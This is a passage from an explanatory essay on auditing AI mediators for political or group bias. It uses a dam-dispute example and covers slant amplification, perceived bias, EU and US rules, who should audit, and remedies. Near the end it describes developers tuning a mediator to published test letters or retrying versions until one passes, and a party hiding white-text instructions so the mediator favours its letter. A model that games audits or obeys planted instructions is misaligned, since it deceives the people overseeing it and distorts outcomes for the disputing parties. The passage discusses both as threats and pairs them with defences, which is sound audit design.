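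(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)).

Suppose the valley's average opinion is 0.40, where 1 means complete support for removing the dam, and the mediator moves every message a tenth of the way towards 0.60. One round of edits shifts the average message by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 1.9, and the average opinion ends up almost 0.04 higher. In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial slant.

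These results come from a model, not from live groups. The model assumes that people never notice the slant or learn to discount it, and a short meeting may end before the effect builds up. Still, the results are a good reason to test whole discussions instead of single messages, and to run some tests over several sessions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also show how to find the cause of a slant. They had the model Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, using the published instructions for X's "Explain this post" button. Most of Grok's claims about anti-abortion posts supported the post, compared with 35% for posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. Without the one that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. An auditor could remove a mediator's instructions one at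 a time and test it on saved transcripts, which is much cheaper than recruiting live groups, and then run live tests of the instructions that seem to matter.

### What participants' ratings show

People don't reliably notice influence, so asking participants whether the mediator was neutral is not a sufficient test, though it would be even easier. In the charity study, participants preferred the facilitators even though the facilitators had shifted some of the money. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these scales, yet the six models showed no significant overall difference in how they changed people's opinions. The high neutrality ratings in the study of 35 mediations therefore don't rule out steering.

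People can also perceive bias that isn't there. Under the hostile media effect, people with strong views on opposite sides each think the same report is biased against them. The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated this in the 1980s by showing the same news coverage to pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian viewers. If the farmers think a summary favours removing the dam and the conservationists think it favours keeping it, both groups' sympathies may be shaping how they read it.

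Perceived bias is better evidence of real bias when opposing sides agree on its direction. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. The hostile media effect can't easily explain why Democrats perceived a slant in their own favour. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

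An auditor at the dam could use the same idea by asking everyone which side a text favours, from −2 (strongly favours keeping the dam) to +2 (strongly favours removing it). The figures below are invented:

| | Farmers | Conservationists | Average of the two | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
| Text 2 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 | 0.2 |

The average estimates the slant that both groups perceive, and half the gap estimates how much each group's sympathies affect its answer. The farmers object equally to both texts, but Text 2 should worry the auditor much more. This calculation assumes that the two groups' sympathies are equally strong. It also leaves out the ten, who may think a text is balanced between keeping and removing the dam and still find their own view missing.

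Some people may also trust an AI mediator for the wrong reason. MINT Lab's *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* summarises a 2025 letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that perceived objectivity may have influenced how participants judged the Habermas Machine. They also argued that trust in the machine may come from misunderstanding design choices such as its ranking method. A resident at the dam might assume that the machine simply finds the valley's common ground, without knowing that a different counting rule would have chosen a different text.

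Experiments disagree on whether people see an AI as more impartial than a human. In one from *For Me or Against Me?*, people saw an AI assistant as a fairer decision-maker than a human research assistant. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people talked to a language model labelled as either an AI or a human. Those who saw the AI label perceived the conversation as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. Within that group, people with more faith in the objectivity of machines perceived more neutrality. An auditor therefore can't assume that the AI label will make a mediator look either more or less neutral.

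A small randomised test could check whether trust in a particular mediator depends on a misunderstanding. All participants would rate the mediator's neutrality, but half would first read a plain account of how it writes the candidate statements and picks the winner, with an example where another counting rule changes the result. If this half gives much lower ratings, some of the other half's trust came from not knowing how the mediator works.

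Ratings of the mediator also don't show how the parties feel about one another. According to Communications of the ACM, the Habermas Machine's designers didn't measure whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents more. The auditor could ask each party about this before and after the discussion, in groups with and without the mediator.

When an auditor has both a randomised test and ratings, the combination suggests where to look next:

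| Randomised test | Ratings | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator shifts decisions | Every group is satisfied | Transcripts, and whether people would accept the cause of the shift if they knew about it |
| The mediator shifts decisions | The group that loses from the shift gives low ratings | Whether that group can identify what the mediator did, and whether the shift disappears when the mediator stops doing it |
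| A large test finds no shift | Opposing groups each perceive bias against themselves | Probably the hostile media effect, but check a sample of the complaints |
| A large test finds no shift | Opposing groups perceive the same slant, or one small group gives low ratings | Missing views and disrespectful wording, which may not affect the decision |

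## Who audits, and what follows when tilt is found

An audit protects the parties only if someone must run it and someone can act on the result. European and American rules now create such duties for some AI systems, but not for most AI mediators.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) allows AI systems on a "high-risk" list only if they meet extra requirements. The list includes AI that helps a judge research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Alternative dispute resolution means settling disputes outside court. It includes mediation, and also arbitration, in which a private arbitrator makes a decision that normally binds the parties.

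The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The outcome must have legal effects for the parties, and the system's purpose must be to help a dispute resolution body with the facts and the law. A system isn't high-risk if the procedure ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation, which excludes most mediation.

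Some cases are less clear. Parties can have a court make a mediated agreement enforceable, and an outcome that binds only one side, such as a trader in a consumer dispute, already counts as having legal effects. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk list, because the category depends on the system's purpose. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can be exempt. For example, a tool that only transcribes court hearings isn't high-risk, but it could be if it also picked out the key arguments for the judge.

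If the dam were in Europe, its AI mediator would probably not be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because it doesn't interpret law. Yet the ten can't refuse the outcome. A drafting system can influence a result as much as an arbitrator's assistant can, but the guidelines cover only the assistant. The European Commission points out that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

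The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one by that month, on quality management. Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (2026) reports that separate transparency duties, meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, have applied since August 2026.

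A 2025 EU directive on consumer disputes requires dispute resolution bodies to tell the parties when a decision involves automated tools, and lets the parties ask for a human review. It applies from 20 September 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also help auditors. An auditor checking how a mediator treats the ten has to know who belongs to the Indigenous community, and EU privacy law treats ethnic origin as sensitive data. Orrick explains that the amendments widen the permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias, if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or less sensitive data wouldn't be enough. The amendments don't require anyone to look for bias.

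The Commission's guidelines name bias, error and opacity as the risks and describe dispute resolution bodies as impartial. This is closest to what mediators call impartiality. But the guidelines only classify systems, so they don't give auditors a benchmark.

### What American rules require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's main requirements. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

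The word "intentionally" makes this mostly a rule about neutrality of aim, so a mediator that changed "sacred" to "culturally significant" through an accident of training wouldn't break it. The exception for visible judgments resembles the output transparency that Fisher and colleagues describe. The order's example of a dogma comes from one side of American politics, and an agency that tested only for that example would violate neutrality of treatment. The budget office left the example out when it restated the principle.

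The budget office's guidance, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lists what agencies must request from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may also ask for the system prompt and the results of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. They should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

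The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has had a contract clause in force since 19 October 2026. A March draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the neutrality principles, and a June draft required them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause drops the ban on ideological judgments and requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend it at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes the outputs more biased.

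Testing outputs shifts the clause from neutrality of aim towards neutrality of treatment, because a test can show that answers are unequal without showing what anyone intended. None of this binds a valley council, but the council could copy the right to test, the right to suspend and the seven-day notice into its own contract.

### Rules for mediators and arbitrators

Professional rules on AI, such as the AFCC's standards for family mediators, mostly address the human who uses it. The American Arbitration Association has started an AI ambassador programme to examine emerging issues, according to Law360's *AAA Launches New Group To Navigate AI In Arbitration*.

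Courts may intervene sooner. A Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect this when the award contains no obvious mistakes, such as invented facts. The practical answer is to keep a log of what the AI wrote and what the human changed, and mediators should do the same.

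### Developer, commissioning body or independent reviewer

Three kinds of auditor could do the work, and each has a different weakness.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the training, the instructions and every version, but may not have the parties' submissions | Low, because a bad result costs sales | Low for each customer, since many can share the same tests |
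| Commissioning body, such as the council | Has the submissions and can reach the parties, but can test the system only if the contract allows it | Partial, because it may want a certain result, or any agreement at all | Skilled staff, whom many public bodies lack |
| Independent reviewer | Has only what the other two provide | High, if the fee doesn't depend on the result and neither of the others chooses the reviewer alone | High, because of the fee and the time needed to learn the system |

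Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the budget office for relying on vendors to evaluate their own models. When users complain about a biased answer, the complaint usually goes to the vendor, which decides whether to act. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, and all of them wanted robust, independent evaluations of AI before purchase.

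Public bodies often can't audit these tools themselves. Weinberg (2026) writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that they routinely waive their audit rights or use them badly, and that no certification standard exists for AI tools in public deliberation. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves dissenting and rare views about as well as human summarisers do, and would rule out any tool that fails. That is a sensible minimum, though human summarisers can be biased too.

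In the best arrangement, the developer tests first and hands over the results. An independent reviewer, whom all the parties have approved, repeats some of those tests and adds new ones. The council keeps the power to suspend the mediator. The reviewer doesn't need the model's weights, only the ability to run the same version with the same instructions as often as necessary.

### When the maker has a stake

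Before the parties agree to use an AI mediator, they should know who made the model, who adapted it, who pays, and whether anyone earns more if the parties reach agreement. They should also see the mediator's instructions and its test results for groups like theirs. A human mediator makes these disclosures personally, but for an AI mediator the organiser has to collect them from the companies involved and should not accept the model's output as a substitute.

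Suppose a parliament wants an AI mediator to draft a common position for AI companies, publishers and trade unions on whether new AI models should need a licence. The maker of almost any leading model would gain or lose from the answer. Switching to a rival's model may not help, because rivals share an interest in rules that are cheap to comply with. A university could run a downloadable model on its own computers to prevent the maker from altering it or reading the submissions, but any tilt the maker had trained into the model would remain.

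A reviewer could run a swap test on company names. If the mediator treats the argument "licensing would delay medical research" better under its maker's name than under a publisher's, it favours its maker. Passing the test would not rule out bias, because the mediator might favour the AI industry's arguments whoever makes them.

Mediators' codes require a mediator to withdraw when a conflict of interest might reasonably seem to undermine the process, even if the parties consent. In a dispute over AI licensing, an AI's maker has a stake in the outcome, so using the AI to summarise, draft or chair would create such a conflict. The parliament should hire a human mediator and use AI only for transcribing and searching. In a dispute over a dam, the maker's general interest in selling AI creates a much weaker conflict, and disclosure should be enough.

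The organiser should also name a person who can stop the system at once, since a model can't be relied on to detect its maker's interests. A replacement mediator should start from the original submissions, because the AI's summaries may carry the tilt that led to its removal. The new mediator should receive what the parties said in private interviews only if the parties agree.

### A minimum protocol

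The organisers of any mediation with real consequences should take these steps, in this order.

1. State the definition and benchmark. At the dam, the organisers might choose neutrality of treatment for the summary and maximum equal approval for the group statement. They name the groups and set the tolerances before the mediator writes anything.

2. Fix the system. They record the model version, settings, instructions and counting rule, and have the supplier keep that version available until the deadline for complaints has passed.

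3. Run the three kinds of audit. The reviewer tests live groups elsewhere beforehand, because that takes too long once a dispute is under way. Swap tests and comparisons of the text with the submissions come before each publication.

4. Publish the thresholds before the tests and the results afterwards. The results should include failed attempts and separate figures for each group, without revealing private submissions.

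5. Let the parties contest how the mediator summarised them. Each resident sees the claims it took from their letter and the sentences that represent them. Each group also reviews the whole text, because a distortion may be visible only there. In an example that Weinberg imagines, a summary presents a split over rural clinics and urban hospitals as agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Someone other than the developer decides on objections and publishes the reasons.

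6. Repeat the tests after each update. New instructions count as an update even if the model stays the same. Swap tests and reruns are cheap enough to repeat every time, while a new live test makes sense only after a major change.

The rule for passing needs care. "The test found no significant tilt" is a bad rule, because a very small test will rarely find any. The organisers should require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within the tolerance. Suppose they tolerate a net tilt of up to 5 percentage points in either direction, and 16% of pairs show a difference in treatment, as in the earlier swap test. With *n* pairs, the interval extends about

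1.96 × √(0.16 / *n*)

on either side of the measured tilt. For 200 pairs that is 5.5 points, so even a perfectly even result would fail. For 1,000 pairs it is 2.5 points, and the mediator passes if its measured tilt is below about 2.5 points. A mediator with no tilt would then pass about 95% of the time, and one with a true tilt of 5 points about 2.4% of the time. The valley's 100 residents can't supply 1,000 letters, so most would have to come from similar disputes.

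People cost much more than computing. Suppose, using invented prices, that a run costs 10 cents, raters earn $20 an hour and live-test participants get $15 each. Running 1,000 letters under each of two labels costs $200. If three raters each spend three minutes on every pair, the rating takes 150 hours and costs $3,000. A live test with 1,512 people costs $22,680, which is far too much for one valley but reasonable if 20 councils use the same system and share the bill.

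### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy should match the cause of the tilt. Hiding the labels won't help if the mediator gives the sacred river little space no matter who speaks for it.

| Finding | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A swap test shows that the label matters | Hide the labels while the mediator writes | The mediator loses relevant context, such as who would bear the harm, and the wording may reveal the speaker anyway |
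| Whoever comes first gets better coverage | Shuffle the inputs, or summarise each submission separately before combining them | More runs; shuffling makes results fair only on average |
| The winning text has little support in one group | Change the voting rule | A less popular text may win, or a small group may block one that most people want |
| One kind of argument gets little space under every label | Publish several summaries, with each group approving its own | More to read, no common text, and readers may choose only the one they like |
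| The text contains slanted wording or invented claims | Require human sign-off | Staff time, and the reviewer's own bias |
| The tilt remains after a fix, or the maker has a serious conflict | Withdraw the system | A human mediator's fee, and a delay that favours the status quo |

Organisers can legitimately change the voting rule before a vote, but changing it afterwards looks like choosing the winner. They should use the old ballots only to show what went wrong, and hold a new vote under the new rule.

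Human sign-off can easily become a formality. The reviewers who checked Consult's work spent a median of 23 seconds per response, a pace at which 10,000 responses would take about 64 hours. Twenty-three seconds may be enough to confirm a theme but is probably too short to notice a missing one. Reviewers would do better to spend the same hours reading fewer responses closely, including extra responses from small groups.

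Withdrawal can also be expensive for the buyer. If a federal agency ends a contract because of a contractor's failure, the GSA's clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, according to Will. A council should negotiate who pays for a replacement before it signs.

If an auditor finds tilt after publication, the organisers should send a correction to everyone who received the text. They should also repeat the vote if the tilt could have changed the result, as the misread rankings did in the dam election.

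### Tuning the mediator to the tests

Hickok warns that AI companies can optimise their models for popular benchmarks while problems remain in real use. If the reviewer publishes all 1,000 letters, a developer can train the mediator to handle those particular letters well. The reviewer should publish the method and some examples, keep the other letters secret until after the test, and then replace them. If a mediator treats both labels alike on 99% of the published letters but only 90% of the hidden ones, it probably learned the published letters in training.

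The parties can't check the hidden letters for slant beforehand, but a small panel with a member from each group could do so in confidence.

A developer can also keep trying until a version passes by luck. If 20 versions all have a true tilt of 5 points, and each is tested on new letters with a 2.4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.976²⁰, or about 38%. The developer should therefore register every attempt with the reviewer before running it. The reviewer can also replay real submissions from past disputes with the labels swapped. These are harder to recognise as a test than a standard set of letters.

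### Writing for the machine

The parties can manipulate the mediator too. The irrigation company could run a public model on 500 drafts of its letter and submit the one that gets the most favorable summary. It could send the same argument under dozens of names, or hide an instruction in white text to put the company's concerns first.

The last two tricks are the easiest to stop. The organisers can verify who sent each letter and count people instead of letters, though identity checks may put off residents who distrust the council. They can also convert every document to plain text and have a person look for instructions to the model.

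Polished writing is harder to deal with, because nobody can forbid residents to get help with their letters. To measure the advantage, the reviewer can take a plain letter, have an editor improve it without adding claims, and run the mediator on both versions. If the polished version gets much better coverage, the mediator should turn every letter into a list of claims for its author to confirm, then write the summary from the lists alone. Confirming the list takes each resident some time, and those of the ten who use an interpreter will need one for this step too.
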